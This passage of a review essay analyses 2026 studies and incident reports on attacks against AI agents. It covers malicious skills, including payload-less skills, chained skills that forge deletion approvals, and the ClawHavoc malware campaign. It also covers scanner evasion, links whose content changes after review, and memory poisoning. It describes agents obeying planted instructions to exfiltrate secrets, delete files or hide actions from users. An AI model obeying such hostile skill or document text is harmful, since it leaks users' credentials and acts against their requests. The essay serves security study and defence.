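The harness made a large difference for some models. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of trials in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that relied on the model's own judgement. The harness also mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, whose overall execution rate rose from 2.3% in Claude Code to 10.7% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model makes the harness nearly redundant, because only five of the samples that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But that count leaves out samples for which Sonnet had written the harmful code in Claude Code without running it.

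### Skills that carry no code

Some attacks contain no harmful code for a reviewer to find. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote skills that described the attacker's goal in vague administrative language and left the agent to write the code. A skill might require the agent to collect the machine's "ambient" properties and report them to an office that monitors reliability. A capable agent works out that these properties include environment variables, where developers often keep access keys, and writes code to send them. The two scanners in the study flagged none of the original skills.

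The researchers combined 12 such skills with 50 ordinary programming tasks, and ran the resulting 600 cases on three models in each of three harnesses. In half the cases the attack was meant to steal secrets, and in the other half it was meant to make the agent download and run a program. The study defines success unusually strictly. A theft counts only if the attacker's server receives the exact secrets, and a download attack counts only if the program runs.

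By that standard, attackers completed the theft in 28% to 77.67% of cases across the nine combinations, and got their program to run in 2.67% to 67.33%. The two lowest results for running programs came from Claude Code. Liu and colleagues credit the harness's restrictions, but MiniMax-M2.7 reached 64.33% in the same harness. Refusals by the other two models probably explain much of the difference.

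The study also proposes an "alignment-security paradox": models trained more heavily to follow rules are easier to deceive. Its main evidence is that GPT-5.4 mini had the highest average rate of complete theft, at 62%, against 36% for MiniMax-M2.7. However, MiniMax often contacted the attacker's server but sent only harmless details, such as the machine's name, because it misunderstood the vague wording. Counting these partial leaks, the rates are 82% for GPT-5.4 mini and 85% for MiniMax. The two models went along with the scheme about equally often, but GPT-5.4 mini was better at working out what the attacker wanted. This is worrying for more capable models, but it is weak evidence about the effect of alignment training.

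Attackers can test malicious skills on their own copy of the agent and keep the version that works best. In a follow-up on 60 failed attempts to run a program in Claude Code, an automated process rewrote the skills after each round. On GLM-5, 31.67% of the attempts succeeded after one round, but only 5% did after the third, when the new wording triggered more refusals.

### Skills that are harmful in combination

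An attack can also depend on several skills. Suppose Ines asks for a summary of some supplier invoices and tells the agent to keep the originals. One skill has the agent record in a progress file that the summary is finished, which is true, and that the originals are approved for deletion, which is false. A second skill has the agent delete whatever the progress file lists as approved. The second skill could pass for an ordinary cleanup tool, and the false approval is in a file the agent wrote itself.

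Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, built chains of this kind automatically. They tested each chain on a copy of the task, found where it failed and revised the skills. The chains had four goals: sending files out, running an outside program, deleting a file and writing false content. Across six models, the agent performed the unwanted action in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the action on the chosen target, so marking a file for deletion was not enough.

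The user might not notice the attack. With GPT-5.4, most attacks succeeded, but the share of automated checks passed on the original task changed by an average of only 2.6 percentage points.

Splitting the attack between skills seems to make it much more likely to succeed. On GPT-5.4, the full chain succeeded in 84.3% of attempts, compared with 17.4% when a single skill contained all the instructions and 3.5% when a skill stated the harmful goal openly. The researchers caution that merging the skills also removed the progress file, so the comparison doesn't isolate either change. It may also favour the chain, which they had tuned through trial runs. When they kept the chain but changed the record to say the action was unauthorised, the agent still went ahead 27% of the time.

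Dong and colleagues also show mathematically why the progress file can't settle whether the agent may delete something. Let *V* be everything the agent consults when it decides, and suppose this doesn't include the user's request. Let *P*₊ be the distribution of *V* when the user has permitted the deletion, and *P*₋ its distribution when the user has prohibited it. For any decision rule based on *V*,

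false approvals + false refusals ≥ 1 − TV(*P*₊, *P*₋)

The first term is the probability of allowing a prohibited deletion, and the second is the probability of refusing a permitted one. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the progress file looks the same in both situations, TV is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. An agent that never deletes a file wrongly would then have to refuse every deletion, including those the user wanted.

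The agent can avoid this limit by checking files against the user's original request. The researchers tested this defence by telling GPT-5.4 to treat files produced under a skill as untrusted and compare them with the request. Attack success fell from 84.3% to 59.1%. But on tasks with no attack, the share of checks passed also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%, a drop few companies would accept.

A fifth kind of chain wastes money. Its skills tell the agent to start another unit of work whenever it finishes one. Average token use was 2.2 times that of normal runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36.4 times on Kimi K2.6. Kimi still passed as many of the task's checks as it did in normal runs, so the user might not notice a problem until the bill arrives.

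### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The studies count different things, so their figures for skill chains (74.2%) and documentation examples (11.6% to 33.5%) don't show that skill chains are more dangerous.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | What counts as success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Extra text in SKILL.md | The skill outscores its original; the agent picks it over an equivalent; reviewers do not block it | 86%; 77.6%; 36.5–100% |
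| Schmotz and colleagues | A hostile instruction, sometimes with a script | A judge finds that the agent carried it out | 41–79% in the main text, 8.6–67.6% in the appendix (ambiguous cases, no policy) |
| Qu and colleagues | Harmful code in examples | The agent writes the code, whether or not it runs | 11.6–33.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Prose with no code | The attacker receives the exact secrets; the attacker's program runs | 28–77.67%; 2.67–67.33% |
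| Dong and colleagues | Several skills tuned to the task | The unwanted action happens to the chosen target | 54.8–90.3%, by model and goal |

Even the same attacks can give very different results in another laboratory. In *SkillAttack*, Duan, Tian and colleagues (2026) reran the Skill-Inject attacks on ten models in OpenClaw. The plainly harmful additions succeeded 13% to 43% of the time, and the ambiguous ones 5% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of the plainly harmful additions, compared with 46.3% in the original test. The two tests used different harnesses, judges and ways of counting attempts.

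Duan and colleagues report much higher success rates for their own method, from 73% to 93% on the skills with plainly harmful additions. But their attacker is the person typing requests to the agent, and succeeds if any of up to five rounds works. These rates measure how easily a hostile user can exploit a skill, not how easily a skill's author can harm an honest user.

A more basic gap is that nobody has measured the whole attack. The chance that a hostile skill harms a particular user is roughly

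P(installed) × P(loaded, if installed) × P(obeyed, if loaded) × P(permitted, if obeyed)

Saha and colleagues studied ranking, selection and review. The other experiments start with the hostile skill already available to the agent, so their rates mostly measure the last two terms. An 80% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a hostile skill in a registry harms 80% of the people who see it, or even 80% of those who install it.

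### Is this just package malware?

Code bundled with a skill poses largely the same problem as the hostile packages programmers have dealt with for years. Attackers first used lookalike names, stolen accounts and replaced dependencies on older registries such as npm and PyPI, which distribute JavaScript and Python packages. The same remedies apply: pinning the version, checking who published it and running it with as little access as possible.

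Even the consent gap is less new than it looks. Many packages run a script during installation with all of the developer's permissions, and developers rarely read every update. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that a skill is worse than a package because it acts in the user's whole environment rather than inside one application. Skills expose people who don't program to the same problem, so there are more possible victims, but the mechanism is the same.

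The objection fails for attacks in the instruction text. A package's code can behave differently on different machines, but a reviewer can in principle trace what it will do. The effect of a skill's text depends on the model, the harness and the user's request. GLM-4.7, for example, had very different results in Claude Code and OpenHands. Fixing the skill's version keeps the words the same, but the agent may still respond to them differently. Scanning a skill for harmful code doesn't help when the agent writes the code itself. A sandbox can still limit the damage, but it can't limit the misuse of tools the agent is allowed to use.

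Add-ons for language models don't have to have this weakness. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, had to list, in a fixed format, every operation they could perform. They ran on the provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed them before publication. But writing one took programming skill, and the format couldn't express a procedure with many steps. Li and colleagues name these limits among the reasons few people adopted plugins. Skills removed these limits by letting anyone write instructions in ordinary language, but this also removed the fixed list of operations that a reviewer could have checked.

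## Malicious skills in public registries and the screening meant to stop them

At the start of February 2026, ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, held 2,857 skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported that anyone could upload one. The security firm Koi examined them all and judged 341 malicious. Of those, 335 apparently came from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

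Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes malicious skills that each looked like an ordinary tool with professional documentation, but had a "Prerequisites" section claiming that the skill needed a helper program. On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected archive, which automated antivirus scans can't open, and it contained a trojan that recorded keystrokes. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site into their terminal. The command fetched a script that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals sell on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, server login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

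The largest group, 111 skills, posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others offered YouTube summaries or automatic updates, and 29 had names that someone looking for ClawHub's command-line tool might type by mistake. Of the six malicious skills outside the campaign, two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor around line 180 that opened whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where users keep access keys, to an outside address.

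Sources differ on who was supposed to install the helper. Koi mostly describes a person following the instructions, as does *From Automation to Infection* (2026) by VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats the same section as an instruction to the agent, which downloads and runs the program itself. Either could happen, because the user and the agent read the same file. The harness can check the command against the permission rules if the agent runs it, but not if Ines pastes it into her own terminal.

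VirusTotal found that one ClawHub account had published 314 malicious skills. The Windows and Mac programs VirusTotal analysed have the same digital fingerprints as Koi's samples, so the two firms were almost certainly looking at the same campaign. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. Some of the additional malicious skills posed as security scanners. Neither firm reports how many people the campaign infected.

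### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

After these reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, examined the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that people could still download. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them.

Two skills posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered password-stealing software to Macs. They used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, but with a new server and a different program. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other, although more than 300 ClawHavoc skills had used the same trick.

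A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that investigators had already linked to ClawHavoc. Its author put the malicious command at the start of a README file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security firm, JFrog, had disclosed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May with a clean verdict from VirusTotal.

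The other two skills made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, with an instruction to always use the supplied referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time, and with it the agent's recommendations to people who had already installed the skill. Commission is common in financial advice, but here the user would mistake a paid placement for the agent's own judgement.

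The last skill, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator would buy at the lowest price before giving the agents their share, which is a form of front-running. When the token went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell as the price rose. Unit 42 explains how the scheme works but doesn't report how many agents joined or how much anyone lost.

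### The study of 98,380 skills

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two sites other than ClawHub. The sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, index skills stored in public GitHub repositories.

The researchers first searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads access keys, and had GPT-5.2 check the instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials, for at most 60 seconds, and recorded its network connections and file access. In these runs, 762 candidates did something suspicious. Two of the researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

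One actor had published 85 of the malicious skills, or 54.1%. These skills impersonated 85 brands and shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. They also had the user or agent download and run a script from an outside server.

The researchers labelled 632 separate flaws in the 157 skills and found 532 of them (84.2%) in SKILL.md. Their conclusion that detection has to focus on natural language is stronger than the data support. Only 209 of all the flaws belong to the categories for hostile instructions, so at least 323 of the 532 must be something else, such as a command to download and run a script. A simple pattern search can often find such commands. The dominant actor accounts for 370 of the 632 flaws, but SKILL.md would still be the main location without that actor. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, 162 of the other 262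 (62%) would be there too.

Liu and colleagues describe two types of attacker. "Data Thieves" download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials, and account for 110 skills. "Agent Hijackers" override the agent's instructions and account for 16. Eight skills did both, and 23 did neither. One hijacking skill, for email, had the agent send the attacker a copy of every message with several recipients, without asking or telling the user. Another barred the agent from using the tool it uses to ask the user questions.

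The evidence for two separate types is that the two techniques rarely occur together, with an odds ratio of 0.11, where 1 would mean no association. But most of the Data Thieves are copies from the one large publisher. If none of that publisher's skills overrode instructions, removing them would raise the ratio to about 0.4, a much weaker separation. The two types still describe different attacks, but the data don't show convincingly that attackers in general specialise in one or the other.

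### Is 157 a lower bound?

To see what they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed. They classed 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session to work, 4.9% as legitimate security tools, and the remaining 93.2% as containing code whose trigger did not fire within 60 seconds. They call this last group "dormant triggers" in the main text and "dormant malware" in an appendix.

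The two names lead to very different totals. If 93.2% of the unconfirmed candidates were malware, the collection would hold about 4,000 malicious skills instead of 157. But ordinary software often contains code that runs only under certain conditions, and the paper gives no evidence that this code was hostile. The result also fits poorly with the paper's statement that most of the 605 skills that had behaved suspiciously but weren't confirmed were benign tools such as credential managers. Those tools would make up more than 7% of all unconfirmed candidates, yet the sample put only 4.9% in that category and had no category for other harmless skills.

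The 1.9% figure is better supported. Applied to all 4,130 skills, it suggests about 78 missed attacks, which would bring the total to roughly 235, or 0.24% of the collection. There may be more among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, since the researchers never ran most of those. The count of 157 is therefore a lower bound, but the dormant code doesn't show that the true number is many times higher.

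The paper also cites a real espionage campaign, GTG-1002, as a case of attackers using a harmless-looking skill to install a backdoor. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) does not support this. In Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran Claude Code, connected it to hacking tools through MCP, and persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The attackers were the agent's users, and the report never mentions a skill. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, before it released the skill format.

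### Why the prevalence figures differ

By these counts, 0.16% of the skills in one study were malicious and 11.9% in another. A third study, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026), scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious, or about 0.1%.

| Source | Where and when | What counts as malicious | Found | Share |
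|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills, first weeks after release | Carries a malicious payload | Not stated | About 17% |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Judged malicious in an audit of every skill | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | As above | 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% |
| Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues | ClawHub, 2026 | Confirmed malicious payload | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
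| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes, January 2026 | Misbehaves in a sandbox, and two reviewers agree | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh, 2026 | Flagged by a scanner, and two reviewers agree | 131 of 134,934 | 0.10% |

Much of the gap comes from registry size. ClawHavoc put 335 skills into a registry of fewer than 3,000. The same 335 would have made up 0.34% of the collection of 98,380. The malicious share that Koi reported fell from 11.9% to 7.7% in about two weeks because the registry grew faster than the number of malicious skills, which more than doubled.

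The date of a scan also affects the count, because registries delete malicious skills once someone reports them. Etteib and colleagues scanned ClawHub when it had 30,228 skills and confirmed that 48 of them, or 0.16%, were malicious. The real share was probably higher, because their scanner was set to avoid false alarms and had caught only about half of the malicious skills in a laboratory test. But twice 0.16% would still be far below Koi's figure.

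Some of the difference is harder to explain. Snyk's total of 3,984 skills falls between Koi's two counts of ClawHub, which suggests the two companies examined the registry at about the same time, yet Snyk reports a rate of only 1.9%. Snyk may have counted a payload shared by many skills just once, or ClawHub may already have removed part of the campaign.

Broader definitions can produce even higher figures. An earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues flagged 26.1% of skills for potentially risky patterns, which include honest mistakes. Cisco's scanner rated 10.7% of skills as critical, but Liu and colleagues calculate that at most 1.1% of its alerts were correct by their standard. These percentages measure how often a scanner raises an alarm, not the share of skills that are malicious.

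A few publishers also account for most of the malicious skills in every count. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Koi sorts its original 341 into four groups, one of which is ClawHavoc. A count of skills therefore depends largely on how many copies one attacker uploaded. It also counts a skill that nobody installed the same as a popular one, so none of these percentages is the chance that the next skill Ines installs will be malicious.

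### How screening works

Static scanners search a skill's files for known patterns without running them. They are fast, need little computing power, and work well on malicious code that attackers reuse. But the same command can be harmless in one skill and malicious in another. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner flagged example commands in documentation and fake passwords in test files. Antivirus engines can miss skills like those in ClawHavoc because the skill itself contains almost no code. When VirusTotal examined one that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool, none of its engines flagged it.

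A language model can read the instructions and judge what following them would do. VirusTotal had Gemini 3 Flash read the same skill along with the resources it referred to, and the model identified the demand to download and run an outside program. The drawback is the cost of reading every skill in full, which Etteib and colleagues tried to reduce by having a small model choose the passages for a larger one to judge. The small model ranks passages by attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of text when computing its output:

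score(*s*) = Σ *Aᵢ*, summed over the tokens *i* in passage *s*

*Aᵢ* is the average attention that token *i* receives in the model's last four layers. The idea is that an instruction can't influence an agent that doesn't attend to it. Only the top five passages go to the larger model for judging. This cut the estimated cost of judging all 134,934 skills from $76 to $34. The larger model found 109 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills this way, compared with 81 when it read each skill in full.

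Reviewers examined 359 skills that the scanner had flagged. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were security tools with offensive uses and 27 were false alarms, but they couldn't agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% leaves out the disputed skills and the security tools. The agreed malicious skills make up only 36% of the 359, so a registry would have to decide what to do with the rest.

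A registry can also run the skill in a sandbox and watch what it does. This can expose a hostile script even if its description looks innocent, but only if the attack happens during the test. A script may wait for a particular date, a real company's network or a second session. Attacks in the instruction text take effect only if an agent reads and follows them, so Guo and colleagues ran a working coding agent inside their sandbox.

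### What the benchmarks show

Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench to compare scanners on a wider range of attacks than criminals have used so far. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones from ClawHub that they treat as harmless. They created 3,214 of the malicious skills by having a language model insert known attacks into ordinary skills, and kept only those that passed a sandbox test. For hostile code, passing usually meant that the attack appeared in the system logs. A skill with hostile instructions could also pass if the agent recognised the attack and refused, so the benchmark includes some instructions that are clearly malicious but didn't work.

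| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |

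The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest scanner collapses on hostile instructions. Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of these attacks. Detection rates did drop for other scanners. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught about 99% of attacks that involved code but 74.8% of those that relied on instructions alone.

VirusTotal did far better on the 703 skills from real attacks, catching 87.9%. Most of these skills used the ClawHavoc method. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. A test using only past attacks would rank it near the top, but that ranking is fair only if attackers keep using the same methods.

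The number of false alarms matters more when malicious skills are rare. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of those that a scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills it flags, then the share of its alerts that are correct is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Sentry's full mode catches 98.4% of malicious skills (*r*) and wrongly flags 23.4% of harmless ones (*f*). About 36% of its alerts would be correct in a registry where 11.9% of skills are malicious, but only 0.7% would be correct if 0.16% were malicious. At that lower rate, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. Sentry would catch about 157 of them but also flag some 23,400 harmless skills, while VirusTotal would flag only about 100 harmless skills but miss 125 malicious ones. The real false-alarm rate may differ because popular skills aren't typical of a whole registry, but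 a registry that blocked everything Sentry flagged would lose much of its catalogue.

Guo and colleagues also tested two older kinds of tool, scanners for software packages and detectors for prompt injection. The tools that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged most of the harmless ones, and one injection detector flagged all 4,000.

### Content that changes after review

Even a perfect scanner can check only the content it is given. In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed how to exploit this limitation with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages using Google's design tool Stitch. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and the records on GitHub.

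The skill contained no hostile code. Its instructions told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as the authority on setup, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details, all of which would be sensible for a new tool. But the documentation link led to a website that belonged to AIR, at an address containing the name Stitch. After the skill passed review, AIR changed the content behind the link.

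According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR got the skill into a marketplace repository with around 36,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried had rated the skill safe. AIR reports that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and collected only the user's email address. The number of agents is AIR's own figure, and the company sells protection against such attacks, but anyone can read the skill's text, which Hoppe found still online in September.

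The attack works because the scanner and the agent read the linked page at different times. Pinning the skill's version doesn't help, since the skill never changes, and neither does scanning the link at publication, when the page is still harmless. Money-radar used the same gap to change its product list, and ClawHavoc's text-sharing pages let its operators replace the malware without changing the published skills.

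An attacker may not need to publish a skill. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by an investor in the company, says AIR found 925 skills that relied on dead links and registered the abandoned addresses. About 134,000 agents had installed these skills. Sequoia writes that AIR "took control" of the agents, but its description supports only the claim that AIR could choose what they would read at those addresses. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that take instructions from unverified outside sources. Banning such links would break many honest skills.

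Updates to the skill itself can also escape review. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises research by Orca Security on a marketplace that scanned skills when they first appeared and again when they reached certain popularity levels. An author could pass the first scan and add malicious content before the next. Users received updates in bulk, with no separate review of each skill. Orca also found that it could inflate a skill's installation count without logging in. Scanning every update would close the gap between scans, but not the one AIR used.

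Unit 42 recommends monitoring the connections a skill makes and comparing them with its documentation. This comparison might expose a hidden server, but AIR's skill listed its link openly. A list of approved domains in Calder Freight's managed settings would be more effective, as long as nobody mistook AIR's website for Google's and approved it. The list would still have to allow GitHub, which the company's developers need and where ClawHavoc's operators stored their Windows download.

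### Flaws left by honest authors

A skill can also be dangerous when its author means no harm. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) looked for accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills that ClawHub held in March 2026. The attacker in this case is an outsider who uses indirect prompt injection to exploit a flaw in an installed skill and run commands on the user's machine.

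Many skills rely on outdated software packages. Of the 3,128 skills whose package versions could be identified, 1,555 (49.6%) used a version with a publicly known vulnerability. In most cases, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. But text supplied by the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of these 1,555 skills, so an alert about an old package is a poor guide to which skills an attacker could exploit.

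Mistakes in the skill author's own code are rarer but more serious. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which text from the agent could run as a command. They reproduced 22 code flaws in a sandbox and exploited 21. One skill for reading e-books sent excerpts to a language model, asked it to write a small program to find the chapters, and ran whatever code it returned. An attacker could hide an instruction in a book to make the model include hostile code in that program.

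The study also helps explain why scanners raise so many false alarms. The researchers estimate that about 910 skills contain a risky installation command in SKILL.md, such as one that downloads a script and runs it immediately. ClawHavoc relied on the same kind of step, so a scanner that flags every such command will flag many skills written by careless developers along with the malicious ones.

The researchers tested whether attackers could exploit these flaws through a working agent. They gave 200 of the flagged skills to an agent running GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, along with outside content that contained a hidden command. The command ran in 48.5% of cases, but usually before the skill had started. For example, an attacker could put a command where an email should name a destination city. The agent copies that text into the command line that starts a travel skill, and the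 computer's shell runs the hidden command before it starts the skill.

Most of these attacks therefore exploited how the harness started the skill, so fixing the skill's code would not have stopped them. When the researchers passed the program's name and its inputs separately, as a parameterised database query does, the shell no longer interpreted the city as a command. Attacks then worked on only 5% of the skills, where they reached a flaw in the skill itself.

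## Memory poisoners: how a false memory is written, retrieved and used

Suppose a customer sends Ines a PDF about a duplicate invoice. A passage near the end leads her agent to save a note that Ines wants billing exports copied to the auditors' upload site, but the site belongs to the attacker. The agent resolves the invoice problem, and nothing else goes wrong that day. Two weeks later, in a new session, Ines asks for the March export, and the agent uploads a copy to the attacker's site.

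The attacker couldn't watch any of this happen, and the plan could have failed at several points. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three conditions that such an attack must meet.

In the first session, the user gives the agent a request *q* and a document *d*. The attacker wants the agent to store a false memory *m*, and has added a passage *P*(*m*) to the document for that purpose. If *M* is the agent's memory beforehand and *W* is the process that writes new memories, the memory afterwards is

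*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *P*(*m*), *M*)

where *d* ⊕ *P*(*m*) is the document with the passage in it. In a later session, the user makes a new request *U*′. A retrieval process *R* selects stored memories, and the model *G* produces a response *y* from the request and those memories:

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

The attack succeeds only if all three conditions hold:

- Written: *m* ∈ *W*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *P*(*m*), *M*)
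- Retrieved: *m* ∈ *R*(*U*′, *M*′)
- Acted on: *y* serves the attacker's goal instead of what the user intended

The stored note rarely matches the attacker's wording exactly, so experiments usually count it as *m* if it has the same meaning.

### How much access the attacker needs

Early attacks required far more access than sending an email attachment does. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentPoison (2024) as assuming that the attacker can write directly to the agent's database. The attacker must then get the planted entry retrieved. AgentPoison does this by searching for a trigger, a short string of text that brings up the entry whenever a query contains it. Someone who could already edit Ines's memory folder would have little need for this method.

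*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that removes the need for database access. The attacker asks the agent ordinary questions that lead it to record chains of reasoning ending in a wrong answer. The agent later reuses this reasoning when another user asks something similar. Wang and colleagues note that the attacker has to prepare separate text for each question they want to corrupt.

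MINJA also works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory, as Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. Claude Code keeps Ines's notes on her own laptop, so a stranger's questions would never reach them. A shared assistant in a company chat channel is more exposed, because it builds one memory from everyone's messages.

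The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* only needs to get the agent to read a document. They can't read or write the memory, don't talk to the agent, and take no part in the later session. At Calder Freight, anyone who can email Ines an attachment has that much access.

### Four ways that text becomes a memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write long-term memories:

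- Explicit instruction: some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as told.
- Standing policy: the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Compaction: the agent summarises a long conversation into memory when its context fills up or the session ends.
- Experience to procedure: the agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a reusable skill.

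Claude Code's auto memory uses both explicit instructions and a standing policy. Once most agents decide to save a note, they write it to disk without any check.

The researchers sorted attacks into six classes and built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. They ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another open-source agent, which can write its own skills. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B. The paper's "attack success rate" measures only how often the agent stored the false memory. A second rate measures how often a stored false memory influenced the agent in a later session. Because both rates come from the same cases, multiplying them gives the share of all attacks that influenced a later session, which the table shows in brackets.

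| Attack class | Channel | Example | OpenClaw: stored (and used) | Hermes: stored (and used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Explicit instruction | A web page tells the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor login | 18.3% (8.1%) | 42.7% (36.8%) |
| Conditional command insertion | Explicit instruction | A document tells the agent to record a login exemption if the user says "yes", which the user then does for another reason | 67.9% (9.4%) | 76.0% (70.5%) |
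| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Compaction | A document repeats in several wordings that two-factor login is optional, so the summary keeps the claim | 45.1% (5.1%) | 85.2% (59.5%) |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | Standing policy | A network guide describes entering passwords on the attacker's site as normal procedure | 8.3% (0.5%) | 64.5% (27.2%) |
| False precedent insertion | Standing policy | A file contains an invented record of a successful job that fetched its settings from the attacker's server | 31.7% (3.7%) | 73.3% (26.0%) |
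| Skill-procedure insertion | Experience to procedure | The agent completes a job that includes the attacker's step, then saves the whole job as a skill | Not applicable | 58.3% (36.0%) |

Since the model was the same, the gap between the two agents must come mostly from how they handle memory. Hermes saves information more readily and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies stored memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas Dash and colleagues report that OpenClaw retrieves them only when the model runs a search. Pulipaka and colleagues describe OpenClaw as loading all its memories, so this may depend on the version or settings. Claude Code is closer to Hermes here, because it loads the start of its memory index into every conversation.

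The rates may not carry over to other models. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers also pasted in the hostile text as a labelled block and told the agent it was untrusted, whereas in real use the agent would fetch the text itself.

### Why injection detectors miss false facts

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection filters against memory poisoning, and none stopped it reliably. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model to inspect the text, caught 67.7% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. PIGuard also raised few false alarms but caught only 38.3%. CommandSans caught 52.3% but flagged 45% of harmless inputs, and DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than poisoned ones.

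PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks that used commands, conditions or repetition, but only 42.5% of those written as ordinary facts or records. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false fact looks just like a true one when it arrives.

Their own retraining results suggest this claim is a little too strong. After training on memory-poisoning examples, PIGuard's detection of the fact-like attacks rose from 18.3% to 46.7%, while false alarms rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. A detector couldn't achieve that if the two kinds of text were indistinguishable. PIGuard may have learned quirks of the test cases, though, since one language model generated them all from templates. The objection does hold in Ines's case, because nothing in a sentence about the auditors' upload site shows who owns the site. A filter would have to check the claim against something outside the document.

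### Getting a document to write a memory

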